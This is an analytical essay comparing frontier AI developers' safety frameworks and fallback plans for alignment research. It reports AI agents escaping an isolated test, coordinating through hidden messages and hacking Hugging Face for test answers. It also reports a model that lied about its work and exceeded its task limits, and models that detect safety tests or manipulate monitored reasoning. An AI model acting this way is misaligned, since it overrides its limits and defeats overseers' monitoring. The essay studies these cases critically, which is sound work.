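The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company has to make a case that its safeguards are adequate. For automated AI research, this requirement also applies to large-scale use inside the company.

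The framework also takes an exploratory approach to models that might act against their developers. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google DeepMind could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. As a safeguard, Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It leaves safeguards for models capable enough to get around this monitoring to further research.

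All three developers have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such a system could push a model across the other thresholds very quickly. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. In its example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

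OpenAI sets its Critical level higher, requiring either a superhuman research agent or several months of producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If that pace lasted a year in Anthropic's example, the gain would be 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold.

Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress merely holds steady, even if it would be much slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reasoning, that progress might then continue at the same pace, is defensible. But the revision resolves an open question in the way that demands less of Anthropic, which had already reported in February that crossing an earlier version of the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Silicon Valley Bank also changed a measure that was causing it trouble. The bank, however,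 had already breached its limit, and Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, so outsiders can object.

### Public goals and outside reviewers

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied less on fixed requirements and more on public reporting. It now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to keep the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

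Anthropic sets out its own plans in a safety roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including misconduct by employees or models. Another is for Anthropic's own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outsiders do in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April 2026, it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

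Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

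An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish criticism. But the policy gives them 30 days to comment and does not yet require them to finish before the board considers the report. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organizations do this kind of work.

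In November 2026, OpenAI brought in four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This outside scrutiny partly answers the complaint that developers assess their own work, but the developers still decide what to do with the results.

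### Allowances for competitors

Each framework also takes competitors into account. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If all the leading developers had strong safeguards, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

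OpenAI can relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than that developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents its measures partly as recommendations for the industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

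### What the developers assume

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest list of assumptions. They expect today's methods of building AI to remain dominant for now. They see no reason for AI to stop at human ability, so they think people will probably need AI's help to supervise it. They are unsure when very powerful systems will arrive but think 2030 is plausible. They think AI could speed up AI research, leaving developers little time to respond to problems.

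Their remaining assumption is that progress will be approximately continuous. Capabilities will not leap ahead while the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, are rising smoothly. This is easy to mistake for a forecast of slow progress. Writing *a* for a model's abilities, *x* for the inputs and *t* for time, the pace of progress is

da/dt = da/dx × dx/dt

This has the same form as the earlier equation for foreclosures and house prices. Shah and colleagues assume that *da/dx*, the gain from each additional unit of input, has no sudden spikes, but not that *dx/dt*, the rate at which inputs grow, will stay the same. Automated research could greatly increase that rate.

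Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements had been made after a model's main training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months. At Anthropic's doubled pace it takes less than four months, and at OpenAI's fivefold pace about six and a half weeks. At these faster paces, a developer could still see a threshold coming if progress were continuous, but would have much less time to build the safeguards.

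Anthropic has also relied on progress being smooth. Its first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin and had used rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but said it might need numerical predictions later.

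OpenAI's main assumption is in its rule that it tracks only abilities it can measure. Some worrying abilities, such as working for long periods without human direction and undermining safeguards, fail this rule or others, so the company studies them without setting formal thresholds. It has a provisional response to each. For example, if a model might be deliberately doing badly on a test, OpenAI would either find a way to bring out its real ability or use a cautiously high estimate of it.

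### The argument from gradual progress

Continuity matters so much to the developers because it would let them learn from their mistakes. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, a flaw in an alignment method should first appear in a model too weak to do irreparable harm. Researchers can then study the flaw, correct it and test the correction on the next model. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024, is a prominent defender of this view.

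Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of being noticed in each generation of models. After five generations, the chance that nobody has noticed it is about 3%. A developer that jumped straight to the fifth generation would have one chance to find it, and would miss it half the time.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike also argued that people only need a model that is roughly as good as human researchers at alignment work and trustworthy enough to help align its successors, so they do not have to align a vastly superhuman system themselves. He expects building such a model to be feasible, partly because checking research is usually easier than producing it.

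The argument works well for flaws that are easy to notice. A bug that makes a model ignore instructions will probably annoy thousands of users within days. The arithmetic fails for a flaw that models conceal, because five generations might all hide it for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges this danger, noting that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Leike's argument also requires developers to correct the flaw before they build the next model, which takes time that a competitive company may not want to spend.

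### Three scenarios for alignment

Anthropic has also considered what it would do if alignment proved very hard. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it described three scenarios and declined to assume any one of them.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient to align advanced AI. The main dangers are then deliberate misuse and AI's disruption of jobs and international politics. Anthropic said its alignment work would then mostly help people benefit from AI sooner, and that it might shift its efforts toward helping governments with the disruption.

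In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the risks, develop safe ways to train powerful models and spread those methods to other developers. It hoped to make progress at the easier end of this scenario by improving its existing techniques, and thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the best hope at the harder end.

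In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety methods could not work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem was nearly hopeless, the response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

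Anthropic named the condition under which its whole strategy would be wrong. Few of the organizations in the earlier cases put anything like this in writing, and Cameron's ministers never published an equivalent. Anthropic also warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so developers should assume they may be in the pessimistic scenario until they have good evidence otherwise. But *Core Views* did not identify an observation that would settle which scenario had come true, so it does not specify what would set off its response to the worst one.

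| Framework | What it prepares for | What it assumes | What it leaves to later judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research | Regular testing and reporting will reveal new dangers in time, and the company can usually keep its safeguards strong enough | Which tests and safeguards will be enough, and whether to pause when rivals are close behind |
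| OpenAI | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | The company can measure the most dangerous abilities and will have time to update its rules before a model becomes Critical | What safeguards a Critical model needs, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, and models that could undermine human control | Progress is roughly continuous, so early-warning tests will raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level | What to do about models that can get around monitoring of their reasoning, and how much to do if rivals do less |

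## The case that developers have no fallback if alignment research falls behind

A safety framework requires a developer to protect a dangerous model before going further. Critics argue that no company has prepared a plan for what it would do if alignment researchers did not yet know how. Their first example is often OpenAI, which once set a public deadline for alignment research.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

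In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team in *Introducing Superalignment* and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then give it huge amounts of computing power to work out how to align its successors. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

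Sutskever and Leike conceded that they might not succeed. But OpenAI published no plan for missing the four-year deadline, and it did not make its scaling plan depend on the team's progress.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote when he left that his team had been "struggling for compute", and *Fortune* reported that it never received anything close to the promised fifth. OpenAI could fairly answer that alignment research continued under other managers and that the original deadline, July 2027, has not passed. Still, computing power was the one resource OpenAI had promised in advance, and the team apparently couldn't get it when other projects needed it too.

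### What insiders said in September 2026

Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026. Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines smarter than people. He now believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a line Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

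His reasons are partly technical. According to *RSI真的来了*, an account of the essay on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Pachocki thinks both main ways to teach a model good behavior are fragile. Developers can reward good behavior in training, but that behavior may not carry over to situations the training left out. In August, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get the answer to a test problem. They obeyed a rule against tricking people but ignored almost every other limit. Developers can also rely on the sense of right and wrong that a model picks up from human writing, but heavy training on hard problems may teach the model to reason its way around its principles.

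OpenAI has also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that the reliability of this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, posted in support. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed Anthropic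 was trying its best.

Executives who warn about their own products are not always reliable. In a post on X quoted by Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. There is still some reason to believe these warnings, because a company that sells AI agents gains little by admitting that it is losing the ability to monitor them, and because Coxon gave up his job.

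Hubinger's remark is about future models rather than today's. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he had called most current models "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about later ones. A developer can therefore do well at aligning the models it sells without having a method for aligning the ones it intends to build.

### Outside assessments

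The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of researchers to grade AI companies twice a year. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), the lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI and its research toward that goal. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. The seven reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate" and objected that methods for spotting misbehavior do not prevent it.

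The institute also looked at what the companies had proposed in case of trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three made this conditional on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time. They also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

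The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it isn't a neutral judge, and its letter grades reflect opinion. Its evidence stops at 3 June, before Pachocki's essay. The finding that the trigger is missing is more solid than the grades, because anyone can check it against what the companies have published.

*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* argues more broadly that developers behave as if alignment were certain to be easy, even though experts disagree widely about how hard it will be. Cryptographers typically spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, while AI companies release a new model every few months and tend to remove safety commitments that become hard to keep. The essay acknowledges making many strong claims with little justification. The comparison with cryptography is still a good one, because in both fields everyone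 who looks for a flaw can miss it.

### Three rival fallbacks

If alignment research fell behind, a developer could try to get everyone to stop development, use its lead over competitors to do safety work, or stop alone. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree mainly about how other companies and countries would react.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors an internationally negotiated slowdown. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* when it came out in July, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains the reasoning. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the offer to slow down was serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown under Plan A or a similar proposal called Plan S. The group would turn to Plan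 B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Plan B means resuming research as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

This is a real contingency plan, with a stated condition for moving from one course to the next. But governments would have to carry it out, so a developer can support it and still have no plan of its own. The American government is reluctant, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Others worry that a halt might never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling, because she thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

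The blogger Scott Alexander's first choice is also a global pause. His second, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the companies most worried about alignment. In "Against SURA" (October 2026), he defended a Plan C in case both fail. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they could, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies caught up.

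Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that in practice Plan C is the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the race. In both, people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up to have room to do good later. Plan C is also hard to carry out because the last safe moment depends on rivals' progress, which they keep secret. A company could easily misjudge that moment and run out of time in the middle of the safety work.

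Supporters of SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") want people at the leading companies to stop now, whatever anyone else does, and tell the public why. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) objects that trailing companies would catch up. He argues that a careful company needs a lead and some market power to take costly precautions such as delaying a risky model.

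Irving (2026) responds with a better version of a unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. One company stops its capabilities research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and invites other companies to follow. If none do, it resumes training.

An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays ahead, 40% if a careless rival takes over, and 5% if everyone stops. If the careful company stops for good, the others follow with probability *q*, and the risk is

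5*q* + 40(1 − *q*)

This is below 20% only if *q* is above 57%. Under Irving's version, the company resumes if nobody follows. If it has lost only part of its lead by then, the risk might be 24% instead of 40%, and stopping is the better choice whenever *q* is above 21%. Irving concedes that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on evidence like that.

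The same sums help explain Buterin's unease. The gap between 20% and 40% is the careful company's own estimate of how much better it is than its rivals, and the rivals have probably made a similar estimate in their own favor. If a rival's true figure is 25%, even stopping for good is better whenever *q* is above 25%.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to, since both want a global pause. He argues that people building something that might kill everyone need an exceptionally good reason to continue. Plan C gives them such a reason only if the safety work can be done in the time a lead provides, and developers expect AI to do much of that work.

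### If AI cannot do the alignment research

Most developers still base their hopes on the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build. If thousands of copies of a model could work on alignment day and night, the difficulty of the problem would matter less. But AI also speeds up capabilities research, so the outcome depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

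Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerously capable model is 36 months away and the methods to align it are 48 months away.

| Effect of AI on research speed | Dangerous model | Alignment methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months late |
| Both four times as fast | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months late |
| Capabilities four times as fast, alignment twice | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months late |
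| Capabilities twice as fast, alignment four times | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months early |

The second row is the best argument for the developers' approach. Even if AI helps both kinds of research equally, the shortfall shrinks from a year to three months, and a developer with a modest lead could cover that by waiting. There is also some reason to hope for the last row, because capabilities research needs enormous training runs that more researchers can't shorten much, while a lot of alignment research can use smaller ones.

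The third row shows the scenario that a developer may be assuming away. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, such as making code run faster. Nobody can score an argument that a future model will not deceive people, at least until the model exists. Developers also now assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and competition would tempt a company only a few months ahead to assign its AI researchers the same way.

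OpenAI has made one choice that hedges against alignment research falling behind. According to 华尔街见闻, Pachocki wrote that a little more computing power would have made the company's models considerably better at mathematics, but that it held back to save the power for automated alignment work. The size of this hedge is unclear.

Trusting the results would be a harder problem. A deceptive AI system could produce alignment research with a subtle flaw, and its developers would be relying on that research because they could no longer do the work themselves. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without stronger AI. OpenAI may therefore need to build stronger AI before it can learn whether doing so is safe.

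If the automated researchers failed, the developer would have to rely on human researchers, whom it had already judged too slow. It would probably discover the failure late, because it can't test AI on the hardest alignment problems until models are nearly capable enough to make those problems urgent. It would then have to choose quickly among the three fallbacks.

### What extra time would buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a good reply to the charge that his company should have slowed down years ago. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or engage in serious deception or cheating, so researchers could not have studied those problems in them. Amodei compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do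 sometimes deceive and cheat, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI pause will likely backfire* made the related point that before 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and mostly wrote theory and argued about philosophy. This point clearly has some merit, since nobody in 2015 could have measured how often a coding agent lies about its work.

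A company can always use this argument to justify waiting a little longer, because next year's models will be more informative than this year's. It could keep putting off the slowdown until the models were too dangerous to study safely. Amodei partly avoids this problem, since he calls for slowing down now and names two developments that persuaded him. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. These developments worked much like triggers, although he had not chosen them in advance.

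Amodei's critics doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and he notes that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The measures now under discussion would gain much less time. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help to build its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, adopting this from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports both measures, but even the longer one would have to be several times as effective to provide the year that Amodei wants.

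Deciding how much time is enough requires an estimate of how hard alignment is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work will make AI turn out well. The promise to stop covers only the case where safe AI is impossible, but alignment could be possible and still take ten years longer than the company has allowed.

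### Whether alignment is already behind

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the limits of its task and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

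Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI tested the model, found a fault and did not launch it, much as defenders of its framework would hope. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Critics can point out that the model was better at its work but less honest about it, so alignment does not automatically improve with ability. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't slow the research that produced it.

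GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, was clearly better aligned than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Pachocki's essay. But GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on the two evaluations, so alignment can decline in a new model even after improving in the previous one.

Even a low rate of misbehavior adds up for an agent that works all day. If an agent cheats on 1% of its tasks, it has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

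A good test result is also less reassuring if the model can detect the test. OpenAI said in December that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. Some of the good behavior developers measure might therefore appear only during tests.

Tests of released models also leave out the unreleased models that worry the critics most. In September, OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. The Hugging Face attack also involved an unreleased model, according to 华尔街见闻, and led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development. One attack cannot show how often internal models misbehave, but Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

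The evidence suggests that developers can catch some serious faults before they release a model. There is much weaker evidence about whether they can control their strongest internal models, and hardly any about superintelligence. A developer would need a fallback in those last two cases.

### Measurements that would show a shortfall

Developers could settle more of this dispute than they have, because they hold most of the necessary data. For each new model, including internal ones, they could start by multiplying the rate of serious misbehavior by the amount of work the company gives the model. If the cheating rate falls from 4% to 0.8% while the number of tasks grows tenfold, the number of incidents doubles.

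Concealed faults need a different test. One group of researchers can deliberately train a hidden flaw into a model and ask another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, to find it. Superalignment's founders planned tests of this kind. They require many trials, because a method that misses one flaw in seven would still find all the flaws in a set of 20 about 5% of the time. If the success rate fell with each generation of models, alignment research would be falling behind even if customers noticed nothing wrong.

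Developers could also record how long they take to correct a serious fault and compare that with the time between models. If researchers discover ten serious faults in each generation and correct seven before the next one arrives, 15 remain after five generations. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after shelving it. That is encouraging as long as the company removed the cause of the dishonesty and did not merely train the model to pass the two evaluations it had failed.

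Finally, companies could separately measure how much AI speeds up alignment research and how much it speeds up capabilities research. The AI Downside notes OpenAI's September announcement that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every day a person works. A separate figure for each kind of research would give a much better idea of which row of the table the company is in.

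## Whether safety frameworks can keep up with a sudden jump in capabilities

Alignment research could go as a developer hoped and still come too late if models improved faster than the developer planned for. Safety frameworks should help, because frequent testing gives a company a chance to notice a dangerous ability early. How much the frameworks help depends on how much warning the tests give and how long the safeguards take to build.

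A capability jump can show up as benchmark scores climbing above their earlier trend, models crossing a threshold long before forecasters expected, or a model doing something in practice that its tests gave little reason to expect. All three have happened since early 2025, and in the summer of 2026 an attack by OpenAI's models led the company to slow its research.

### Scores above the trend

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models released years apart. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, then extended it with a range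 that should contain the next record-setting score nine times out of ten.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 (older models) | 127–138 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160–168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | 162–171 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 164–174 |

GPT-6 Astra was about three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead, with a score of 174 that the trend would not have reached until April 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the score notable but cautioned that it was only one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved scores by about a point on average, so it doesn't matter much whether 174 is just inside or just outside the range.

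Waiting for a score clearly outside the range for older models would be a mistake, because a real break in the trend can look like ordinary variation for months. The first reasoning models began a period in which progress ran at more than twice its old pace, yet the score of one of them, o1-mini, was within that range.

The index can also miss a jump in one dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the success rate of the company's models in capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI's best score on the general index rose only from 150.0 to 150.3 over roughly the same months, though Epoch AI's data do not include the model that scored 76%. A model can also score high on the index and still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at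 real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models at the top of the index real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

### A forecast that was years out

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute then checked with the help of the nonprofit SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

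The date mattered because the median expert thought the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. The experts also thought that better safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could undo most of that increase. Anyone who trusted their dates would have expected to have at least five years to put both in place.

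However, the models' ability had been growing gradually for over a year, and the forecasters had not noticed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a Google model released in February 2024 could already beat the median expert virologist, and an Anthropic model from that October ranked in the 75th percentile. This supports the developers' case, because a company that ran the test on each new model would have anticipated the result.

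A high test score also doesn't prove that the danger has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial of whether AI helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that access to AI made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. Forecasters can greatly underestimate how soon AI will reach a given score and still assume too readily that the score reflects its effects outside the test.

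### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case for the developers, because it began inside a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several research models it never intended to release. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some found ways to leave messages for each other and get online. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or realize how important it was.

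That incident happened on 4 July, when the agents' activity brought down an internal system. OpenAI closed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents were online and exchanging messages again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, looking for solutions to a test they were stuck on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorized but carried on, while others refused to take part.

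Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To see the most they could do, it deliberately left off the protections it uses for customers, as it explained when it disclosed the attack on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The main protection left was the isolated environment, so OpenAI was relying on its models being unable to do what it was testing them for. Japan's emergency center near Fukushima had a similar weakness, because the kind of accident it was built for made it unusable.

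There was no warning in the general index, where GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was two points below the trend. Agents running that model played a smaller part in the attack, and an unreleased model of about the same size did most of the damage. The agents shared discoveries and computing power, which OpenAI believes let them do far more than any of them could have done alone. Testing one agent at a time would not measure this gain.

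Other developers have this problem too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents that summer. In Meta's case, an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly, and the model got onto the internet and hacked a third party's system.

### The slowdown in August

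While investigating the attack, OpenAI was also testing Astra, a model that had no part in it. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The company had first treated a released model as High, the level below Critical, in February.

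The company then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI revealed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. It had also extended its monitoring of agents, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, for example, monitoring would use 6% of the total.

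The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, nearly six weeks after its alarm went off. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but it did not publish a measurable standard that the run had to meet.

### What OpenAI had prepared

OpenAI had made some preparations by July. It had decided in December 2025 to plan as though each new model might reach the High level for cyberattacks, and it had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble. Most of the gaps concerned training and internal testing.

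| Need | Before the attack | Added afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A way to recognize a dangerous model | Definitions of High and Critical, with tests for each | A plan to revise the framework |
| Monitoring | Many large training runs and most internal coding agents | All training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Isolation | A tested environment that relied on shared software | Stricter isolation, with work moved over piece by piece |
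| Authority to stop | An incident response plan | Clearer rules on who can halt a run |
| Safeguards for developing a Critical model | A requirement to have them | The safeguards themselves |

The failure in the second row is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI had the monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors. Still, using a fifth more computing power for one set of tests would have been a small hedging action, much like the waterproof doors at Tokai Daini.

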